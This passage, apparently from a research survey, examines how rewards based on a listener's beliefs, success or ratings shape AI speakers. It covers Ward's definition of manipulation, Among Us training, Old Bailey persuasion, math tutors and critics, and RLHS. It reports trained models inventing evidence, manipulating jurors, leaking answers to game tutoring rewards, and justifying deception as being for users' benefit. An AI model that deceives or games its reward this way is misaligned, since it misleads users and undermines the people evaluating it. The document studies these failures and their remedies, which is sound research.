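The two objectives differed significantly only in the last two rows. Yang and colleagues suggest that the goal-inferring assistant treated the bystander's movements as noise and froze the bystander to remove it. The other assistant assumed that the bystander moved at random when it predicted the user's options, so it had less reason to interfere.

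These percentages depend on comparing the trained assistant with a random one. In one layout, the bystander starts trapped in a corner, and the trained assistant leaves the box where it is. This counts as a loss because a random assistant would sometimes move the box, although an assistant that did nothing would have left the bystander just as stuck. The measure also concerns the bystander's control over its future, which isn't the same as its return.

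In a preliminary test, Yang and colleagues rewarded the assistant for the sum of the user's and the bystander's empowerment. Of the 106 layouts in which the user-focused assistant had disempowered the bystander, the new objective increased the bystander's empowerment in 52% and made no significant difference in the rest. But the user earned significantly less reward. Weighting the two people equally was a choice, and Yang and colleagues point out that there is no correct answer to who should come first.

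### A definition based on harm

An assistant may also gain by misleading another person's assistant about what that person wants. Ward (2022), in *On Agent Incentives to Manipulate Human Feedback in Multi-Agent Reward Learning Scenarios*, uses this problem to define manipulation. An agent has an influence incentive over another agent's action if that action would have been different had the first agent not played its optimal policy, whichever best responses the other agents had chosen. This is a manipulation incentive if the influence also lowers the second agent's utility, and a cooperation incentive if the influence raises that utility.

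Ward's example has two teams, each made up of a person and an AI assistant that make vaccines. The assistants don't know what their users want and have to learn it from what people say. Ward, Toni and Belardinelli (2022), in a conference abstract with the same title, give the numbers. A team's reward is

θN₁ + (1 − θ)N₂

where N₁ and N₂ are the numbers of vaccines of each type and θ is how much that team's user favours type 1. An assistant can make 90 of one type or 50 of each. The manipulating team's assistant can threaten to destroy all the vaccines unless the other team's user withholds honest feedback.

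Suppose the manipulating team's user has θ = 0.9, the other user has θ = 0.1, and each assistant makes its own batch. If both users are honest, the assistants together make 90 of each type, and both teams get 90. If the threat leads the target's assistant to make type 1 instead of type 2, the manipulating team gets 0.9 × 180 = 162 and the target gets 0.1 × 180 = 18. The threat has lowered the target's utility by 72, so it is manipulation by Ward's definition. But if the target's assistant now believes its user has θ = 0.9, it will estimate the user's reward at 162, and a benefit test based on that estimate would show a large gain.

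As a remedy, Ward proposes a shared value prior, an assumption built into the assistants that all the users want similar things. The abstract formalises this as the users' θ differing by less than some ε, and shows that the threat stops being worthwhile if ε is at most 1/18. Making 50 of each type is worth 50 to any user, while making 90 of type 1 is worth 90θ, which is more only if θ is above 5/9. By symmetry, 90 of type 2 is better only if θ is below 4/9. If the users name different types, one θ is above 1/2 and the other below it. With a gap smaller than 1/18, both must lie between 4/9 and 5/9, where 50 of each is best. The manipulating assistant can therefore learn what its own user wants from the other user's honest answer, and a threat would destroy that information.

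The assumption may be false, as it is in the example above, where θ is 0.9 and 0.1. The assumption can also encourage an assistant to interrogate the other user for information. In a comment on Ward's post, Rohin Shah objected that the assumption is a temporary solution at best, because once an assistant has learned all it can about what its own user wants, it can start manipulating the other user. Ward accepted the point and was unsure whether he endorsed the assumption, but he thought it was the right type of solution.

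A constraint that never let the speaker's influence lower the target's utility would rule out manipulation as Ward defines it. But enforcing it requires knowing the target's utility, and Ward proves that manipulation can make this impossible to learn from behaviour. If a manipulator can make any target behave in any way, and doesn't care which target behaves which way, the targets' behaviour carries no information about what they want. Even if nobody is manipulating the targets, the same problem arises when the observer can't tell whether anyone is.

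### Manipulation that helps

Even a perfect constraint on harm would allow a speaker to deceive listeners for their own good. Suppose a doctor tells a patient that a harmless condition is dangerous, and the frightened patient takes up exercise and lives longer. The doctor has influenced the patient's actions and raised the patient's utility, so this counts as cooperation under Ward's definition.

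On the opposing view, the doctor has manipulated the patient anyway, by bypassing the patient's judgement instead of informing it. Sharma and colleagues don't define manipulation, but their account of disempowerment supports this view. They hold that people are disempowered to the extent that their beliefs are inaccurate, their value judgements aren't authentically their own, or their actions don't fit their values. The patient's belief is false, so the lie is disempowering however well it turns out. Sharma and colleagues also argue that people have to discover their values for themselves, and that an AI that substitutes its own judgement for theirs risks disempowering them even if it means well.

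The patient may also turn down a job or buy expensive insurance because of the imaginary illness, and a test that measures only exercise and health would miss those harms. A broad enough measure of utility would include them, though, so they don't show that deception is wrong when it helps overall. To show that, one must also claim that people have an interest in making their own decisions based on true information, beyond any benefit they get from the result.

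This view allows some influence. Teaching and therapy are meant to change people, and Sharma and colleagues accept that adults may choose to defer to someone else. They also think safety should come before empowerment when a user is in an acute crisis. Diana's case is harder because the trainer can influence her without deceiving her. Carroll and colleagues note that nudging her while she is tired could still be paternalistic, since she may have good reason to want to be left alone.

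A designer who lets a speaker lie whenever lying helps is relying on an estimate of benefit that the speaker's own training may have distorted. When Williams and colleagues had their trained models write out their reasoning before answering, the models almost always justified harmful advice by appealing to the user's well-being, and often showed a willingness to deceive users for their supposed benefit. Such reasoning may not reflect how a model reaches its answer. A separate penalty for false messages avoids relying on an estimate of benefit, but it also forbids some lies that would have helped.

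## Listener-based rewards in training language models

Developers of language models face the same choices when they reward a model for what it says to a listener. They can reward the model for changing the listener's beliefs, for the listener's success at a later task, or for the rating the listener gives. In most experiments so far, the listener is another language model. A program can question such a listener after every message and reset it between conversations, so influence and benefit are much easier to measure than with people.

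Measurements on simulated listeners may not carry over to people. *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing* (Moore, 2026) found that language models prompted to play human listeners fail to reproduce how people's beliefs change during a conversation. A speaker trained on simulated listeners may therefore learn to exploit weaknesses that people don't share.

### Rewards for moving beliefs towards the truth

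*Training Language Models for Social Deduction with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Sarkar, Liu and Xia, 2025) trained language models to play a version of the game Among Us. Four crewmates do tasks in a grid of rooms while one imposter, whose role is secret, tries to kill them. When a player reports a body, everyone talks in free text and then votes on whom to eject. The crewmates win if they eject the imposter or finish their tasks.

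Before the discussion and after each message, the program asks every living crewmate whom it would vote for, and records the probability it gives to the real imposter. B is the sum of these probabilities. The crewmate that has just spoken earns

r = B(after the message) − B(before the message)

If a message raises the probability that two crewmates each assign to the imposter from 0.3 to 0.5 and leaves the others' unchanged, the speaker earns 0.4. The change is measured from what the crewmates believed just before the message. A message that draws suspicion away from the imposter reduces the speaker's reward, so a crewmate that confused the others and then corrected itself would gain nothing overall.

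This ties the reward to the truth about the imposter, but not to the truth of the message. Sarkar and colleagues found that crewmates sometimes made up evidence and said whatever was most convincing. The formula encourages this because it is linear in probability. Suppose a crewmate thinks there is a 60% chance that Red is the imposter and a 40% chance that it is Green, and a listener is evenly split between the two. If the crewmate moves the listener's probability for Red to x, its expected reward is

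0.6(x − 0.5) + 0.4((1 − x) − 0.5) = 0.2x − 0.1

The expected reward is highest at x = 1, so the crewmate does best by making the listener certain, even though the evidence supports only 60%. An invented sighting may do that better than an honest account of the crewmate's doubts. If the reward were the change in the logarithm of the probability, the best x would be 0.6, which would remove the incentive to exaggerate. However, an invented sighting would still earn reward if it brought the listener to 60%.

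Sarkar and colleagues already use the logarithm to train the listeners. At each survey, they penalise each crewmate by −log of the probability it gave to the real imposter. This gives the listeners a direct incentive to learn which messages to believe.

Agents trained with both the listening penalty and the speaking reward won twice as often as agents trained only on the game's own rewards. Most of the improvement came from the listening penalty rather than the speaking reward, and models trained without the speaking reward often shared their suspicions anyway. The experiment is therefore better evidence for training listeners on the truth than for rewarding speakers for influence.

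The imposter receives the same belief reward with the sign reversed, so it earns reward for leading crewmates away from the truth. It learned to accuse other players in return and to imitate how crewmates talk. Crewmates that had not seen the murder tended to support other players' claims, which sometimes helped the imposter. After the two sides had trained against each other for several rounds, the crewmates won between 51% and 56% of games. Training on the truth made them hard to exploit, but they still fell for some deception.

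When the crewmates all trained together, they also sometimes learned to win without useful messages by staying silent, so that speaking identified the imposter. Sarkar and colleagues prevented this by keeping one crewmate's policy fixed, since this convention fails if one crewmate doesn't follow it.

Rewarding a speaker for convincing others of the truth may also work slowly. In an appendix, *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) describes a critic that earned reward when it convinced a judge of the correct verdict on another model's answer. The critic's reward increased only slowly.

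### Rewards for moving beliefs in a chosen direction

Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, used a similar reward that doesn't depend on the truth. A language model plays the prosecutor in historical cases from London's Old Bailey court, and a larger model plays a juror. The prosecutor sees a fixed list of evidence and has three turns to argue for conviction. Its reward is

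r = μ₃ − μ₀ + 0.1f

where μ₀ and μ₃ are the juror's probability of convicting at the start and after the third turn, and f rewards the correct output format. Losses count here too, but a loss means that the juror has become less willing to convict, even if the defendant is innocent.

Wei and colleagues trained prosecutors against a neutral juror, whose probability started at 0.5, and a stubborn one, whose probability started at 0.1. After 100 training steps, the smaller of their two main models raised the stubborn juror's probability by 0.86 on average, compared with 0.49 before training. It also invented more than six pieces of evidence per game, up from about one. After training, nearly every game with the stubborn juror contained false information, compared with 73% of games with the neutral one.

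The prosecutor in Kamenica and Gentzkow's example could not earn anything on average from such a reward with any test. The judge's belief in the defendant's guilt rises after a flag and falls without one, and these changes cancel out on average because a listener who knows how reliable each message is can't expect their own belief to move in a particular direction. The prosecutor can earn a positive average reward only if the judge underestimates how often defendants are guilty or trusts the prosecutor too much. The reward therefore gives the speaker a reason to look for errors in the listener's judgement.

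Honest persuasion can also earn this reward. Wei and colleagues measured the association between each of 42 persuasion strategies and the juror's final belief, adjusting for case difficulty and experimental set-up. Misrepresenting evidence, inventing evidence and pressing the juror to change its belief had some of the strongest associations, but logical argument was also associated with larger shifts. The reward doesn't distinguish between these strategies, so training can favor whichever is easiest to learn.

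A penalty for deliberate lying would miss some of the invented evidence. Wei and colleagues asked the model whether claims the prosecutor had made up were true, given the evidence. Later versions of the model were worse at recognising that the same claims were false, and the models made more mistakes when asked during the trial than outside it. Training the models to detect fabrications did not reliably make them argue more honestly.

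The best results came from combining instructions about acceptable strategies, a few honest demonstrations and a penalty for unacceptable strategies. The penalty relies on a judge that can identify those strategies. In the main experiments, the same model played the juror and checked the prosecutor's arguments, so the juror and the checker may share blind spots. The fixed list of evidence also makes false claims much easier to find than in ordinary conversation.

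### Tutors that give away the answer

Rewarding the listener's success removes the incentive to convince it of something false, at least when the program can check the listener's answer. Dinucu-Jianu, Macina and colleagues (2025), in *From Problem-Solving to Teaching Problem-Solving*, trained a language model to tutor another model in mathematics. After each conversation, the student attempts the problem several times, and the tutor's reward is

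r = s + (p − 1)λ

Here s is the fraction of attempts that are correct. The value of p is 1 if every judge accepts the conversation and 0 otherwise, so λ is the penalty for a rejected conversation. The judges are copies of another language model that check whether the tutor was helpful and whether it gave away the answer.

The easiest way to raise s is to tell the student the answer, which is still in the conversation when the student makes its attempts. The table shows results on 500 problems the tutor had not trained on. The gain is the student's solve rate after the conversation minus its solve rate before.

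| Tutor | Student's gain (percentage points) | Conversations that gave away the solution |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 11.3 | 29.3% |
| λ = 0 | 36.2 | 89.5% |
| λ = 0.5 | 30.9 | 25.1% |
| λ = 0.75 | 25.3 | 10.6% |
| λ = 1 | 24.7 | 18.4% |
| λ = 1.25 | 29.1 | 15.1% |
| λ = 1.5 | 21.2 | 5.4% |

Without a penalty, the tutor gave away the solution in nine out of ten conversations and had the largest measured gain. Tutors with a low penalty also learned to reduce the problem to fragments such as "2+3=?", even when instructed not to. This left the student with only the last step.

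The reward doesn't subtract what the student could do before the conversation. This doesn't change what the tutor learns, because training only compares rewards within a group of eight conversations about the same problem. A conversation that confuses the student counts against the tutor if others in the group went better.

How large the penalty has to be depends on the problem and the judges. Suppose that telling the answer always leads to a correct attempt, that the judges catch it with probability d, and that they accept every conversation in which the tutor only gives hints. Telling earns 1 − λd, while hinting earns s, so telling is the better policy whenever

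λ < (1 − s) / d

If hints lead to a correct attempt 60% of the time and the judges catch 80% of giveaways, the penalty λ has to be above 0.5. It has to be larger for harder problems, because hints lead to a correct attempt less often, and with weaker judges, because they miss more giveaways.

A penalty of 1 would always be enough if the judges caught every giveaway. But at λ = 1, the tutor still gave away the solution in 18% of conversations, as assessed by an independent model. The training judges may have accepted some of these giveaways, and training may not have eliminated others.

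Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues also tried giving every rejected conversation a fixed reward of −1, however well the student did. This reduced giveaways to 5.3%, but the student gained only 12.6 points, barely more than before training.

*Evaluating Answer Leakage Robustness of LLM Tutors against Adversarial Student Attacks* (2026) reports that one tutor model gave away the answer in 14% of conversations with an ordinary simulated student, but in 48% when a multi-agent system tried to extract it. A penalty for giving away answers that works with a passive student may therefore be too weak for a persistent one.

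### Testing the student without the tutor's words

Macina, Kapur and Sachan (2026), in *The Assistance Dilemma*, changed the test so that giving away the answer would no longer raise the student's score. After the conversation, the student attempts a variant of the problem with different numbers or a different story. The program hides everything the tutor said, so the student can see only what it wrote itself. If q₀ is the student's success rate on the variant before any tutoring and q₁ is its success rate afterwards, the measured gain is

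(q₁ − q₀) / (1 − q₀) if q₁ is higher than q₀, and q₁ − q₀ otherwise

The program estimates q₀ before training begins and never shows it to the tutor, so the tutor can't inflate the measured improvement by lowering this baseline.

This test comes much closer to measuring what the student has learned, but it did not stop the tutor from giving away solutions. A tutor trained on this gain alone still did so in 61% of conversations, and its students gained just as much as those of a tutor trained not to. Macina and colleagues explain that giving away solutions no longer raised the tutor's reward but didn't lower it either, so training did not discourage it. The test also hides only the tutor's words, so a student that copies out the tutor's method can still use it on the variant.

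They therefore added two checks by a language-model judge. If the tutor says something false, confirms a mistake or hands over the solution, the conversation gets a fixed penalty instead of the measured gain. Handing over the solution no longer raises the gain, so there is no need to balance telling against teaching. The same settings worked for models with between 4 billion and 27 billion parameters.

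The formula penalizes losses at a lower rate than it rewards gains, because it divides only gains by 1 − q₀. Suppose a student's baseline success rate, q₀, is 0.5, and a tutor's risky explanation raises it to 0.7 in half of conversations and lowers it to 0.3 in the other half. The student's average success rate stays at 0.5, but the tutor's bonus is +0.4 when the rate rises and −0.2 when it falls, an average of +0.1. A separate discount for long responses reduces the gains somewhat. The difference between the two rates grows with q₀, so the incentive to gamble is strongest with students who already do well. Dividing losses by 1 − q₀ too would remove this incentive.

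Human tutors gradually withdraw their support, for example by setting work for the student to do alone. Training also made the model tutor do this less, because the benefit comes after the conversation ends and the reward did not measure it. A tutor that never withdraws its support may leave students dependent on it, which is the problem raised earlier by the forgetful two-door listener. The trained tutor did ask students to justify their reasoning more than twice as often as before, although the reward did not explicitly include this.

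The student in these experiments can't show lasting dependence because it is a fixed model that retains nothing between conversations. It can use what it wrote a few lines earlier, but it never learns mathematics. Testing for lasting dependence would require a student that changes over time, or real people.

### Critics rewarded for better revisions

In some tasks, giving away the answer is not a problem. Xie, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching Language Models to Critique via Reinforcement Learning*, trained a critic to critique programs written by another language model. The other model revises its program after reading the critique, and the critic receives a reward of 1 if the revision passes every test and 0 otherwise.

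The program samples a group of critiques for the same starting solution and adjusts each reward:

A = (R − average R of the group) / standard deviation of R in the group

where R is the critic's 0 or 1. Other critiques therefore serve as the baseline. If the starting solution was already correct, a critique that leads the listener to break it scores below one that leaves it alone, so the critic pays for damage as well as earning reward for repairs. But if every critique in the group leads to a broken revision, they all score zero, even though silence would have been better.

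The table shows results on CodeContests, a set of difficult programming problems, after one revision. The last two columns are percentages of all solutions.

| Critic | Solutions passing all tests | Wrong to right | Right to wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.88% | – | – |
| Untrained model | 8.36% | 2.30% | 1.82% |
| Model trained to imitate good critiques | 8.36% | 3.52% | 3.03% |
| GPT-4o | 10.67% | 4.85% | 2.06% |
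| Model trained on the listener's success | 11.76% | 4.73% | 0.85% |

The trained critic repaired about as many solutions as GPT-4o, an older model from OpenAI, but did better overall because it broke fewer than half as many. After imitation training, the critic repaired more solutions than the untrained model, but it also broke more, by nearly the same amount, so the pass rate didn't change. When the critic trained on the listener's success gave feedback over five rounds of revision, the pass rate rose to 16.24%, and the share of solutions it broke was still 0.85%.

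The reward counts only whether the revision works, so it would be just as high if the critic wrote the whole solution and the listener copied it. Xie and colleagues found that revisions guided by the trained critic resembled the original programs less than revisions guided by the untrained model did (average similarity of 0.31 against 0.48). They interpret this as a greater willingness to recommend major changes, but it could also mean that the critic supplies more of the answer itself. Either way, someone who needs a working program benefits, but a student who needs to learn programming might not.

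The tests can also leave out qualities that matter, such as efficiency. A program that just meets the time limit earns the same reward as a fast one. On a second set of problems, revisions guided by the trained critic exceeded the time limit in 16.6% of cases, compared with 10.5% for the original programs, although more of the revisions passed overall. Xie and colleagues name efficiency and safety as goals for future work.

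A critique can be useful without being accurate. *Critique-RL* (2025) objects that rewards like this one train helpfulness only indirectly, and adds a separate training stage for judging whether an answer is correct. Xie and colleagues' results give some support to treating helpfulness and judging correctness as different skills. Their critic's score for judging correctness, out of 100, rose from 61.2 to 68.6 during imitation training, but only to 69.1 after training on the listener's success.

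A single revision is also a noisy test of a critique, because the listener may succeed despite a bad critique or fail despite a good one. *Towards Better RL Training Data Utilization via Second-Order Rollout* (2026) describes a related problem in which critics earn reward for a correct verdict reached through faulty reasoning. To address this, the paper has the listener produce several revisions from each critique and counts how many are correct. Models trained this way became better at both solving problems and criticising solutions.

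*ReCrit* (2026) makes the change in correctness the target of training, and defines sycophancy as turning a correct answer into a wrong one after criticism. Suppose a rule gives +1 when a wrong answer becomes correct, −1 when a correct answer becomes wrong, and 0 when correctness doesn't change. For a given starting answer, this rule ranks critiques in the same order as Xie and colleagues' reward, but a designer can also make the penalty for spoiling a correct answer larger than the reward for fixing a wrong one.

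### Feedback after the consequences

When no test can check the listener's result, developers often rely on ratings. A speaker can raise a rating by making the listener too optimistic, as the models that falsely confirmed bookings did. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tried to prevent this in *RLHS* by showing the evaluator what followed the conversation before asking for feedback.

Their main example is a shopping assistant. The user needs a product with a certain feature but has to ask the assistant which products have it. Liang and colleagues define the user's true utility as 0 for buying nothing and −1 for buying a product without the feature. If the user buys a suitable product, the utility is the lowest price of any suitable option divided by the price the user paid.

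Suppose the user wants an 8K television and none of the three on offer is 8K. An honest assistant leaves the user with a utility of 0. If the assistant instead claims that the cheapest one is 8K, the user expects a utility of 1, buys it and gets −1. Ratings would favour the lie if given straight after the conversation and the truth if given after the television arrives.

Since waiting for real consequences would be slow and sometimes harmful, Liang and colleagues simulate them:

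1. A simulated user talks to the assistant and decides what to buy.
2. A language model simulates the outcome, such as whether the product has the feature.
3. An evaluator, also a language model, sees the outcome and compares the conversation with another one. Training makes the preferred kind of answer more likely.

The baseline is another conversation, not what would have happened without an assistant. A bad purchase therefore counts against the assistant only if it makes the evaluator prefer the other conversation.

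Under immediate feedback, simulated users' satisfaction rose during training while their true utility fell below zero. With simulated outcomes, both rose. Liang and colleagues then tested the two kinds of assistant on 200 people:

| Measure | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained on feedback after simulated outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| Rating straight after the conversation (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
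| Rating after learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

The immediate ratings of the two assistants were nearly the same, although one was far worse, and its users would have done better on average by buying nothing. This is stronger evidence than most of the other studies offer because real people made the choices, but the products were imaginary and the assistants' answers were written in advance.

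The method depends on keeping the assistant's claims out of the input to the model that simulates the outcome. If that input includes a false claim that a television is 8K, the model may simulate an 8K television, and the assistant then gets a good rating for lying. Liang and colleagues point out that leaving the conversation out of the simulator's prompt avoids this. They argue that the simulator's mistakes then give the assistant no incentive to mislead, because nothing the assistant says can change them.

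But the assistant still affects which product the user chooses. If the simulator consistently overrates one product, training would reward the assistant for steering users towards it, even though the assistant couldn't cause the simulator's mistake. Liang and colleagues also acknowledge that a simple simulation may miss consequences that develop over many stages.

The feedback can also omit lost opportunities. In the study with people, buyers learned whether their product met their needs, but those who bought nothing learned nothing more. An assistant that wrongly said no product was suitable would lower a user's utility from as much as 1 to 0, and the user would have no reason to change the rating. To catch that loss, the program would have to show users what they could have bought as well as what they did buy.
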